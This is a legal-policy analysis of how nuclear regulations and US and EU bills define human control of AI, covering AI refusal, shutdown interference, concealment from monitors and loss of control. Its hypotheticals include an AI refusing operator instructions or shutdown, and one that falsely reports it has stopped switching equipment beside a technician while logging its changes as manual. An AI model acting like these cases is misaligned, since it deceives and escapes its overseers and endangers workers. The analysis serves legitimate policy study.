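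Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires only that the people who oversee a system be competent, and does not specify how many are needed. Article 14 places no duty on the control-room operator, whereas the NRC can suspend or revoke an individual operator's licence as well as penalise the company. Operators earn that licence by passing examinations, which could serve as a model for testing the people who oversee AI.

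### Whether these rules exclude AI

Only a person can hold an operator's licence, because Section 11 of the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (2024) defines an operator as an "individual" who manipulates the controls. This definition does not necessarily bar an AI system from moving control rods, since automatic equipment has done so for decades and the NRC has never treated it as an unlicensed operator. Every power reactor has a protection system that inserts the rods by itself when readings pass a set limit, and many reactors can adjust their rods automatically to hold a steady temperature.

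The stronger barrier is probably the NRC's review of changes to a plant. Under section 50.59, a company must get a licence amendment before making a change that could cause a new type of accident or that more than minimally raises the likelihood of an important malfunction. A neural network doesn't follow a rule that engineers can write down and check, as a conventional controller does, so its developer would have to show by some other means that it never withdraws control rods when it should not. The company would therefore find it hard to argue that installing one was too small a change to need approval.

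The consent rule is harder to apply because paragraph (j) doesn't specify how detailed the consent must be. An AI system might, for example, adjust the temperature of the water entering the steam generators every few minutes to save fuel. The control-room operator could consent to each adjustment, or could treat switching the system on at the start of a shift as consent to everything it does until evening. Consent to a whole shift's adjustments is reasonable for a simple controller, because the operator knows how it will respond, but with a learned controller the operator would be consenting to actions that nobody had predicted.

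Operators can always shut a reactor down by hand, the equivalent of Article 14's stop button, but reaching a safe state also requires cooling the fuel. Immediately after shutdown, the fuel still produces about 6% or 7% of its full-power heat, and pumps or natural circulation must carry this heat away for days. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but three of them melted down after the tsunami disabled their cooling. Even an AI system that controlled only the cooling pumps could therefore do great harm.

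### How plants isolate their computers

Section 73.54 of the NRC's regulations, adopted in 2009, requires a company to protect the digital systems and networks that serve safety, security and emergency preparedness from cyberattack, along with any support equipment whose compromise would harm those functions. The company must also have a cybersecurity plan that the NRC has approved.

The idea of cutting a plant's networks off from the internet comes from NRC guidance and is not a requirement of the regulation itself. The guidance describes layers of increasing security, where data can flow out of the most secure layers but not back in. Plants often enforce this with a data diode, a device with a light transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other, so that no signal can physically travel back in. A cloud-hosted AI model could then receive vibration data from a pump but could not send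 a command to slow the pump down.

People can carry data around a diode. A technician who updates a controller from a laptop or memory stick brings outside software into the secure layer, so plants also check portable devices. An operator can also bypass the diode by reading an AI system's advice on an office computer and then acting on it in the control room, and device checks would not detect bad advice.

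Section 73.54 is also designed to protect against attacks, so it would do little to prevent mistakes by an AI controller that a company installed itself. The NRC's separate quality and design requirements for safety equipment would have to prevent such mistakes.

### What Part 53 would allow

The existing rules are designed for large reactors with a staffed control room. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a framework that would suit other designs, and in October 2024 the NRC proposed one, called Part 53. It would replace the fixed staffing table with a staffing plan for each plant. The company would have to show that it had enough staff by analyzing the tasks that people perform.

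The largest change concerns reactors that can protect the public in an accident without any human action. Some small reactors are designed to do this by using so little fuel that heat escapes through their walls without pumps. The company running such a plant would train and test its own operators under a programme approved by the NRC. They would work under a general licence, and the NRC would not examine and license each of them. They would still need to receive plant data and be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they were, even at another site.

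Part 53 would also make it easier for a reactor to follow demand on the grid. Under the existing rules, a remote electricity dispatcher cannot raise a reactor's power without the consent of the licensed operator at the controls. The proposal would let the reactor respond to a dispatcher's requests as long as a licensed person or an automated control system could immediately refuse any that threatened safe operation. An automated system could therefore have the job of refusing unsafe instructions, although legislators usually treat an AI system's refusal of an instruction as a danger.

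The proposal relaxes the rules for people because of the reactor's physics, not because the software has become trustworthy. It does not permit AI to run a reactor unsupervised, and a company could not qualify by adding a better AI controller to a large conventional reactor that still needs its cooling pumps.

### The NRC's autonomy levels and Diablo Canyon

In May 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a strategic plan for AI that describes "notional" levels of increasing autonomy. The plan is not a regulation, but the levels help NRC staff judge how closely to examine a proposed use of AI.

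| Level | What the AI does | Example at a plant | How the operating rules would bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A conventional controller | No change |
| 1: Insight | Helps with work that does not affect safety, security or control | Searching documents | Little effect |
| 2: Collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect safety, which a person checks and carries out | Advising when to add boron | A licensed operator must still act |
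| 3: Operation | Makes decisions and acts under human supervision | Adjusting water temperature by itself | Licence amendment probably needed; unclear how specific consent must be |
| 4: Fully autonomous | Operates and adapts without human supervision | Running the reactor alone | Conflicts with the rule that an operator be at the controls |

The AI at Diablo Canyon fits level 1. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, reported in 2025 that the plant used AI only to scan millions of pages of federal regulations and compliance documents. The plant's engineers need to find the right page among decades of records, and they can usually catch a mistake easily by checking the original.

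A tool's level depends on what people do with its output. If the same software retrieves an outdated maintenance procedure and a crew follows it on a safety valve, the software has affected safety even though it isn't connected to any equipment. State senator Scott Wiener, whose AI safety bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was comfortable with the document search but worried about AI's role growing at such a sensitive site. He wanted the government to build its capacity to set standards for these uses.

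### What the ATOMIC Act would do

The main nuclear AI bill in Congress is the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, which has not become law. Reps. Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs introduced it as H.R. 9965 on 27 July 2026, and ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reported that it was before the House Science, Space and Technology Committee.

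Under the bill, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, would run an evaluation programme using the department's national laboratories. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026) lists model behaviours the laboratories would look for, such as generating sensitive nuclear information, bypassing safeguards, deceiving people and acting unpredictably when the stakes are high. The laboratories would also help write containment procedures and technical standards. The Energy Department would report to Congress within a year, advise whether new laws were needed, and update the report annually until the programme ended after seven years.

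Developers would have to give the laboratories secure access to their models and the technical information needed to evaluate them. According to Jacobs' office, this duty would apply only to companies that had invested at least $2 billion in developing AI within the past five years. Deseret News describes a wider test, which a company could also meet by using an enormous amount of computing power to train its models. It reports that the bill defines advanced AI by a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations "per second". "Per second" is probably a mistake, since such thresholds normally count the total operations used in training, not a computer's speed.

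A company that trained a very large model on less than $2 billion would be covered according to the newspaper but not according to the sponsor. When asked whether small developers could escape testing, Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio replied that many of them train their models on the answers of larger models, so testing the large models would effectively test the small ones too. That is only partly convincing, because a copied model may keep the original's knowledge of nuclear physics but lose the training that made it refuse dangerous requests, and tests on the original would not detect that.

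### What counts as an AI nuclear incident

The bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident", as Deseret News reports it, has five limbs that cover quite different events.

One part of the definition of an incident covers generating technical information or help that is likely to serve someone in unlawfully developing, acquiring or using a nuclear weapon or nuclear material. The phrase "may likely serve" refers to what the answer could be used for, so an incident could occur even if nobody acted on it. This part is hard to apply because much of nuclear physics is in textbooks. An explanation of fission helps a bomb-maker only slightly, while step-by-step instructions for shaping a plutonium core help a great deal, and the laboratories would have to decide where between the two an incident begins.

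Another element is the generation of restricted data, a category of secret information that the Atomic Energy Act also defines in section 11. It covers data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Unusually, information can be restricted data from the moment someone thinks of it, without an official classifying it. A model that worked out a weapon design from published physics could therefore generate restricted data without access to any secret document. The developer might not recognise the result as secret, which is a good reason to have people with security clearances do the testing.

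Loss of control of "nuclear weapons, material or facilities" is the part of the definition closest to the reactor rules. The reported wording leaves unclear how much control people must lose, for how long, and whether the AI must be the cause. Suppose an AI system at a power plant ignores an operator's command to open a valve, and the operator switches to manual control and opens it 90 seconds later. The operator lost control of one valve but arguably not of the facility. If the plant's staff were locked out of every control for an hour, the definition would clearly be met.

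Another part of the definition covers a foreign terrorist organisation or adversary that gains unauthorised access to "such a system", manipulates it or interferes with it, presumably meaning the AI system. On that reading, hackers who stole access to a model to ask it about weapons would cause an incident even if no nuclear site was involved. The remaining part covers scheming behaviour relating to nuclear weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles. Other federal bills also use the term "scheming behaviour".

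The loss-of-control limb does not match the companies the bill covers. The AI most likely to run equipment at a plant is a specialised controller from an industrial supplier, which would rarely have spent $2 billion on AI or trained a model of the largest size. The laboratories could still test whether a general-purpose model would try to break into a plant's computers or misbehave as an operator's assistant, but the bill would not give them access to the small controller that adjusted the water temperature.

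The ATOMIC Act would provide for evaluating AI but would not ban it from nuclear plants. Jacobs calls the bill's measures "common-sense guardrails", but Caprio told Deseret News that the work was "not putting guardrails on it" and that any such limits would come later. Caprio's description is more accurate, because a plant could install AI the day after the bill passed, subject to the same NRC rules as before. Neither account mentions a power to stop the release of a model that failed a test, although Maloy wants models tested before the public can use them.

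### Who decides to launch a nuclear weapon

Legislators have been more willing to set firm limits on AI in nuclear weapons. One reason is that the military has no commercial reason to automate the decision to launch. Another is that in the United States the president alone already makes that decision, so legislators can protect an existing human decision without working out which of thousands of actions need approval.

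An early bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system that lacked "meaningful human control", or to have such a system select or engage targets for a launch. The bill, which lapsed without becoming law, defined meaningful human control as human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of "the time, location, and manner of use".

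That definition is useful because it lists the choices that people must keep. If an officer chose the target but software chose when to fire, the system would not meet the definition. But it defines "meaningful human control" as "human control" of certain things, so it does not settle how much a person must know or how long they must have to think. The spending ban covers only money to "use" a system without such control, so it would arguably have left the Pentagon free to build one.

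Congress took a milder approach in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024. Section 1638 makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The safeguards it mentions include checking that an order comes from the command authorities, and the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires "positive human actions". This means a weapon should not fire unless people act to fire it, so silence or a lost connection must never count as an order.

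Section 1638 is broader than the 2023 bill in that it covers communications as well as weapons. An AI system that filtered messages to missile crews, for example, could endanger nuclear safeguards without selecting a target. But section 1638 is only a statement of policy, so it bans nothing and has no penalty.

The AI Guardrails Act, which Sen. Elissa Slotkin introduced as S. 4113 on 17 March 2026, would turn the policy into a ban. Her office's summary, *AI Guardrails Act*, lists launching or detonating nuclear weapons as one of three uses of AI that the Defense Department could not pursue, because the decision to launch should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". The bill would also restrict autonomous weapons in general, but the Secretary of Defense could waive that restriction in writing, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), which mentions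 no waiver for nuclear launch.

A flat ban avoids having to measure human control, but it makes the meaning of "launch" matter more. Once the president has given the order, computers help to transmit it, check it and guide the missile. If any of that software counts as AI, a ban on AI in the launch could cover systems that carry out a human decision exactly as intended. A ban on AI only in the decision to launch would avoid this.

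### The Senate's 2026 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted this narrower approach in its defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would categorically prohibit using AI and autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but would allow AI to help choose nuclear targets.

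For autonomous weapons and military AI more widely, the bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase comes from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which has never clearly defined it. The committee tried to define it by requiring that people be able to supervise a system, intervene or terminate it, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. They must also receive adequate monitoring data, and the system must record how it selected its targets. Like Article 14, the list covers monitoring, intervention and stopping but includes no general requirement to approve each action.

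Judgment is a looser standard than control. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding on Monday that a defensive system may shoot down any incoming missile until Friday, and the system could then fire many times without anyone choosing a target. Under the 2023 bill's definition, that commander would probably not have meaningful human control, since software would select the targets and decide when to fire. The bill's phrase "ultimate human responsibility" is looser still, because a person can be responsible for a decision they had no practical chance to change.

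Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the bill as essentially banning AI that would launch nuclear weapons or apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This leaves unclear whether the human judgment condition applies to nuclear launch as well as lethal force. If it does, AI could take part in a launch decision as long as someone considered the human judgment appropriate. The Arms Control Association's account supports an unconditional nuclear ban, and it is probably right because it is more specific about that provision and quotes its wording.

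The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill in the U.S. Congress, would class AI that selects nuclear targets or carries out a launch or detonation as a "high-consequence" application. An official at the level of under secretary or above would have to approve any such application in writing before the military used it. Each application would also need realistic tests, fallback procedures and clear instructions for trained operators to override or terminate it. The department would normally notify Congress 15 days before the first use, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The Arms Control Association reports that Gillibrand also proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting altogether, but the committee left the ban out.

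The committee sent its bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Congress, 2026), to the full Senate on 15 June 2026. Four months later, the House had passed its own defence bill, but the Senate's version had only been through committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress had not enacted a final version by early December. The launch ban is therefore not yet in force, and it will become law only if both chambers keep it in the text they send to the president.

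| Instrument | Standard of human control | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act | "Meaningful human control" of targets and of the time, location and manner of use | Launch and targeting | Lapsed |
| Defence act for 2025, section 1638 | "Positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision | Weapons, communications and execution of orders | In force, as policy only |
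| AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113) | Ban on AI | Launch or detonation | Bill |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656) | Senior approval, with override and termination procedures; ban on AI targeting | Targeting, launch and detonation | Bill |
| Senate defence bill (S. 4784) | Ban on AI for the launch decision; "appropriate levels of human judgment" elsewhere | Launch decision; autonomous weapons and military AI generally | Reported by committee; not enacted |

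These standards do much less to regulate the information that reaches the person who decides. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. If an AI warning system made the same mistake today and the president believed it and ordered an attack, a human would still choose the targets, time and manner, and people would still carry out the order, so the attack would not violate a ban on AI making the launch decision. Under the Senate bill, the most relevant safeguard would be the duty to give operators adequate monitoring data, but they would have only minutes to use it.

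## When does an AI system legally count as refusing direction?

No American statute or federal bill appears to treat an AI system's refusal of direction as a separate legal category. The nearest terms are "loss-of-control scenario" and "scheming behavior" in federal bills, and evasion of control in California's SB 53. These terms overlap less than their names suggest, so a system that declines one dangerous instruction counts as out of control under one bill and as working normally under another. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent term because Article 14 regulates what people can do to a system rather than how the system responds.

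### Four kinds of incident in the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, in the sponsor's text for the U.S. House of Representatives, lists four events that count as a "covered incident" if they happen outside red-teaming or other structured testing. One is "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" a covered system. This event concerns only the instruction to shut down, so a system that ignored every other order would not meet the definition of this event.

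The instruction must be lawful, but the bill does not define "lawful" or specify who must give the instruction. Someone who logs in with a stolen password and orders the voltage system to shut down has presumably not given a lawful instruction, so the system could resist without causing this kind of incident. It is less clear whether a manager at the electricity company gives a lawful instruction by ordering a shutdown that would breach the company's duty to keep supplying power. The interference also doesn't have to come from the AI, so an employee who disconnected the stop button would probably cause a covered incident.

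A covered incident also occurs when a system's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, whether or not anyone gave an instruction. Another occurs when a system hides a "capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.

The remaining event is a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The bill gives four illustrations:

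- behaving contrary to an instruction in a context relating to critical infrastructure "or another high-stakes context"
- altering operational rules or safety restrictions without authorisation
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour

The instruction in the infrastructure example must come from the developer or operator, but unlike the shutdown instruction, it need not be lawful. If an electricity company told the voltage system to falsify the readings it sends to a regulator, and the system declined, it would have behaved contrary to an instruction in critical infrastructure. Only the requirement of an unintended goal could exclude this refusal from the definition of a loss-of-control scenario.

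The bill does not define "operator". The word could mean the AI company that hosts the model, because a covered entity is one that "operates" a covered technology. If so, the voltage system could ignore the electricity company's instructions without meeting the infrastructure example. But the bill requires a covered entity under an emergency order to notify "each operator or user" of the technology, which makes sense only if some operators are outside the covered entity. The electricity company is therefore probably an operator too.

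### S. 2938: any one of seven behaviours

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2025), in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, use the same term much more broadly. Their bill, S. 2938, has not become law. It defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which an AI system does any of the following:

- behaves contrary to its instruction or programming by human designers or operators
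- deviates from rules that they established
- alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operates beyond the scope that they intended
- pursues goals different from those that they intended
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity"

An unintended goal is one item on this list, whereas the Kill Switch bill makes it the test for the whole category. Harm appears only in the last item, so read literally, a system that records voltage in volts when its rules call for kilovolts is in a loss-of-control scenario. A lawyer might argue that the word "otherwise" implies that the first six behaviours must also be unpredictable and harmful, but the drafters did not include that condition in any of those six items.

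Some of this breadth is tolerable because the bill does not punish anyone for a loss-of-control scenario. The definition mainly determines what the Department of Energy would test for. The department would collect data on how likely each advanced system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a term that includes loss-of-control scenarios, scheming behavior and attempts at either. Developers would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day if they refused to take part in the programme or released a system without taking part. The definition would cause more trouble if another legislature copied it into a law that imposed fines for incidents.

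"Scheming behavior", a term that also appears in the ATOMIC Act, is behaviour "to deceive human designers or operators". The bill's examples are hiding true capabilities and objectives, and attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. The word "to" suggests that the behaviour must be intended to deceive. On that reading, a voltage system that misleads the control-room operator by reporting the wrong setting because its sensor has failed is not scheming.

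### California, New York and Illinois: evasion and harm

California's SB 53, the only one of the three state laws already in force, mostly requires something more serious than disobedience. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a model can create a catastrophic risk by evading "the control of its frontier developer or user" but only if there is a foreseeable and material risk that it will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model can also create such a risk without disobeying anyone if, with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

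SB 53 uses different tests for a "critical safety incident", which is an event rather than a risk. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised and "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". A single injury is enough for loss of control to qualify. SB 53 does not define loss of control or specify whether the developer or the user must lose it.

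Deception is the only relevant kind of incident under SB 53 that requires no harm. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count. Although the law refers to evading the control of a "developer or user", deceiving a user is not enough to meet this definition, so the voltage system would not meet it by deceiving only the control-room operator.

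The Future of Privacy Forum groups New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 with California's SB 53 because their definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm and also cover models that use deception to evade their developers' controls. The description of the harm requirement is slightly too general for California, whose deception test requires only increased risk. Under New York's definition, a model that openly ignored instructions from its control room and hurt nobody would probably not cause a critical safety incident.

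### When a capability is enough

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, defines superintelligence by a system's capabilities. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the Act treats a system as superintelligent if it outperforms people at most cognitive tasks or could plan and execute humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Neither test requires the system to have disobeyed an instruction.

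The bill would also ban any system with a lesser trait, which it calls a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a Reason opinion piece against the bill, quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate AI research, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed any of them. Resistance to shutdown might qualify even if none of the six describes it, because it arguably "could lead to" a system capable of disempowering people.

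The sponsors clearly had this behaviour in mind. Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* lists "subverting shutdown commands" among the dangerous capabilities whose removal a new federal agency would supervise. Stan reports that a later summary describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. Including these traits makes the ban far wider than the Kill Switch bill. If a system could disable its own shutdown control but never had, it would fall outside the Kill Switch bill's shutdown provision, but its developer might be committing a crime under the Sanders bill.

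Regulating the capability to resist shutdown makes sense because a legislature that waits for a powerful system to resist may be too late to act. But the capability is hard to separate from ordinary skill, since any AI agent that can administer a server can probably also stop the process that would switch it off. Under the bill, violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, though Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

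*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026), which Rep. Brad Sherman offered to a House bill in June, went further still. It would have extended a definition to AI that "may possess" one or more "indicator properties" of shutdown avoidance, so it could have covered a system that had never avoided a shutdown. The same paragraph of the amendment covers "instrumental goal presentation". This is probably a slip for "preservation", which means that a system protects its current goals because changing them would stop it from achieving them.

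*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) also defines risk by an AI's potential. Its definition of an AI security risk includes the potential to substantially reduce someone's ability to oversee, control, disable or terminate the AI, if that person "has authority or responsibility to do so". Those covered include developers, deployers, users, auditors and government agencies. The amendment would have exempted companies from antitrust law when they shared information about such risks or agreed to delay a model because of them. A broad definition does little harm when it is used to let companies cooperate, but the condition about authority would also be useful in a stricter law.

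### The proposals from late 2026

Under the SAFE AI Act, liability for unintended actions against third parties would depend on the outcome and the developer's intention. A system could therefore ignore its operator without making anyone liable, as long as no third party was harmed. Conversely, a model that followed a badly written instruction exactly might still take an unintended action against a third party.

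The MONITOR Act relies on government approval before a model's release, so it depends less on how it defines misbehaviour after release. But officials deciding whether to approve a model would still need some standard for judging one that resisted instructions in testing.

The Future of Privacy Forum found that the Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, did not require actual harm in its definition of a critical safety incident but left out deception of the developer. The definition was therefore broader than the state laws for a model that openly escaped control and narrower for one that did so secretly. Neither the November revision of Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) nor the other two proposals is known to contain an express rule on AI that refuses instructions, so the Kill Switch bill's infrastructure example is still the closest provision in Congress.

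### The elements side by side

| Definition | Whose instruction or control | Must the instruction be lawful? | What conduct counts | Unintended goal needed? | Context or harm needed | Act or capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch bill: shutdown | Not specified | Yes | Sabotage of, or interference with, a shutdown instruction | No | None | Act |
| Kill Switch bill: serious harm | No instruction needed | Not applicable | Conduct that a developer or operator did not intend | No | 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Act |
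| Kill Switch bill: concealment | No instruction needed | Not applicable | Hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No | None | Act |
| Kill Switch bill: loss-of-control scenario | Developer or operator | No | Pursuing a goal, for example by disobeying or by subverting monitoring | Yes | Critical infrastructure or other high stakes, in the example about instructions | Act |
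| S. 2938: loss-of-control scenario | Human designers or operators | No | Any of seven behaviours | No | None, except in the last of the seven | Act |
| S. 2938: scheming behavior | Human designers or operators | No | Deceiving them | No | None | Act |
| SB 53: evasion | Developer or user | No | Evading control | No | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Risk; harm must follow for an incident |
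| SB 53: loss of control | Not specified | No | Undefined | No | Death or bodily injury | Act |
| SB 53: deception | Developer only | No | Using deception to subvert controls or monitoring | No | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Act |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar | Similar | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None | Not applicable | Displaying a precursor trait | No | None | Capability |

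### Five cases on one grid

Suppose the voltage system runs on a model that an AI company developed and hosts, and that the model is large enough for all these texts to cover it. The control-room operator gives it instructions in ordinary English. The three texts in the table below have the most detailed tests for what a system does.

| Case | Kill Switch bill | S. 2938 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
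| Safety refusal | Probably not, unless it blocks a shutdown | Yes | No |
| Ambiguous instruction | Depends on what "goal" means | Probably | Probably not |
| Software fault | Only if it blocks a shutdown or causes very serious harm | Probably | Perhaps, if it injures someone |
| Developer and infrastructure operator disagree | Probably not | Yes, whichever one the system obeys | Probably not |
| Apparent compliance | Yes, if the system hides its actions from a monitoring mechanism | Yes | Only if it also deceives the developer and raises catastrophic risk, or injures someone |

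The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act isn't in the table because a system's legality under it would depend on what the system can do, not on whether any of these events has happened. An event could still be evidence, since a system that has hidden its actions once has shown that it can.

### The safety refusal and the "unintended goal"

A control-room operator misreads a screen and tells an AI system to raise a line's voltage to 20% above normal. The system declines because that voltage would burn out customers' equipment, and its developer trained it to decline such instructions.

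Under S. 2938, a system that refuses a dangerous order from a control-room operator creates a loss-of-control scenario, because it behaves contrary to an instruction. This is true even if the system followed its programming, since the bill covers behaviour contrary to "instruction or programming". A member of the public who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent is probably not an "operator", so the bill would not count that refusal. If the Department of Energy applied the definition literally, a model would appear more dangerous each time it prevented an accident by refusing an instruction.

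The Kill Switch bill handles this case better. The developer intended the system to have the goal of protecting equipment, so the refusal should fall outside the definition. This depends on reading "developer or operator" to mean that a goal is unintended only if neither of them intended it. If a goal were unintended whenever at least one of them had not intended it, nearly every safety refusal would count, because the person whose request the system declines usually wanted something else. The bill's wording allows both readings, but it's hard to believe that its sponsors wanted to treat ordinary safety training as a loss of control.

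The infrastructure example is better read as only an illustration of how a system might pursue an unintended goal. The sentence structure supports this reading, because the examples follow the phrase "including with respect to", which depends on the pursuit of such a goal. But the refusal matches the example's words exactly, so someone could argue that Congress decided to treat any behaviour contrary to an instruction in critical infrastructure as a loss of control.

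The goal test also excludes some refusals that should worry a regulator. Suppose a repair crew needs a line switched off, and the system refuses because it has learned to avoid power cuts. The developer intended it to avoid power cuts, but not this one. The refusal falls outside the definition if the goal is described as "avoid power cuts", but inside it if the goal is described as "avoid power cuts even when a crew needs one". The bill does not specify how precisely to describe a goal, so the developer would naturally choose the broader version. A specification written before the event would be better evidence of the intended goal than the developer's later recollection.

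None of this helps if the instruction is to shut down, because the shutdown provision has no goal test. Suppose the system takes 20 seconds to finish a switching sequence before it halts, so that the grid is left in a safe state. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act provides for this kind of stop, but under the Kill Switch bill, someone could call the delay "interference" with a lawful instruction. A short delay that the developer designed is more naturally read as carrying out the instruction. An outright refusal to stop would almost certainly count as interference, however good the reason for it.

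Under SB 53, if an AI system refuses openly and harms and deceives nobody, the refusal is neither evasion with catastrophic consequences nor a critical safety incident.

### The ambiguous instruction

A control-room operator tells an AI system to "take the north line down," wanting the line disconnected. The instruction could also mean lowering the line's voltage, and the system lowers it by one step.

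S. 2938 probably covers this mistake. The system may not have acted contrary to the words of the instruction, but the bill also covers acting beyond the scope that people intended and pursuing goals they did not intend. Those tests depend on what the operator intended, so a system that faithfully followed a badly worded instruction could be in a loss-of-control scenario.

The Kill Switch bill does not define "goal", so the result depends on whether a single voltage change can count as one. If it can, the system pursued a goal that the operator had not intended, and many misunderstandings in a control room would become covered incidents. If a goal has to guide the system over a longer period, the system's goal was to do what the operator wanted, and it misunderstood. This second meaning fits better with the bill's other examples, such as subverting a shutdown mechanism.

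Under SB 53, a misunderstanding does not count as evading anyone's control. If a technician touched a live line because of a misunderstanding and was injured, lawyers might argue over "loss of control", but the control-room operator could have corrected or stopped the system at any time. The law probably does not cover an injury caused by bad communication.

### The software fault

A control-room operator tells an AI system to restore an earlier voltage setting, but a bug discards the command after the system receives it.

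The Kill Switch bill's goal test works well here, because a program that loses a message isn't pursuing a goal. The fault would be a covered incident only under another provision. If it caused a blackout that cost $100 million, the provision on unintended conduct would apply. If the lost command was an order to shut down, the question would be whether a bug can "interfere". Interference, unlike sabotage, need not have a purpose, as when static interferes with a radio signal. One supporter, in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Lieu, wanted companies to be able to shut down a system that "malfunctions, causes serious harm, or slips out of human control". That suggests the bill's backers were worried about malfunctions as well as disobedience, though a press release is weak evidence of what a statute means.

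Under S. 2938, the system has behaved contrary to its instruction, and the bill does not require a reason for the behavior. The bill's reference to programming is less helpful, because a program with a bug does exactly what its code specifies and behaves contrary only to what the programmer meant.

SB 53's word "evading" suggests more than a bug, but the law does not define "loss of control," which could include a bug that injures someone. The bug's location would also matter, because the law excludes from catastrophic risk any harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. If the electricity company's own interface dropped the command before it reached the model, the developer would have a strong case that its model did not contribute to the harm.

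### When the developer and the infrastructure operator disagree

The developer has given the system a rule never to cut power to a hospital. During a severe shortage, the electricity company orders the system to disconnect a district that includes a hospital, because otherwise the whole region could lose power. The hospital has backup generators, but the system still refuses.

When an operator's instruction conflicts with a designer's rule, S. 2938 leaves the system no acceptable choice, because refusing is contrary to the instruction and obeying deviates from the rule. The bill sets no order of priority between them. This is a serious flaw for infrastructure, where the developer and the electricity company will often have different information and legal duties.

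The Kill Switch bill prohibits neither refusal nor obedience here. The refusal is probably not a loss-of-control scenario, because it serves a goal that the developer intended. Obedience probably would not be one either, because the bill's relevant example is altering a safety restriction without the authorisation of the developer or operator "as the case may be", and the electricity company has authorised the change. However, the phrase "as the case may be" works only if it is obvious whose authorisation matters.

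A legislature could use Latta's wording to resolve this, by giving priority to whoever has the authority or responsibility for the decision. Electricity companies are responsible for deciding which customers to disconnect in a shortage, so the company's order would prevail on that question, while the developer would decide who may retrain the model. Latta applied the condition only to powers such as monitoring and termination, so the legislature would have to extend it to ordinary instructions. The legislature would also have to deal with contracts in which the developer reserves the final say.

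SB 53 has no priority rule either, but it needs one less. The system refused openly and remained under its developer's control, so "evading" poorly describes what it did. But if the regional grid then failed and people died, the electricity company could plausibly argue that it had lost control of the model, and the developer would answer that it had never lost control.

### Apparent compliance

A control-room operator tells an AI system to stop switching a capacitor bank while a technician is working beside it. The system replies that it has stopped, but it keeps switching the bank to hold the voltage steady and logs each change as manual.

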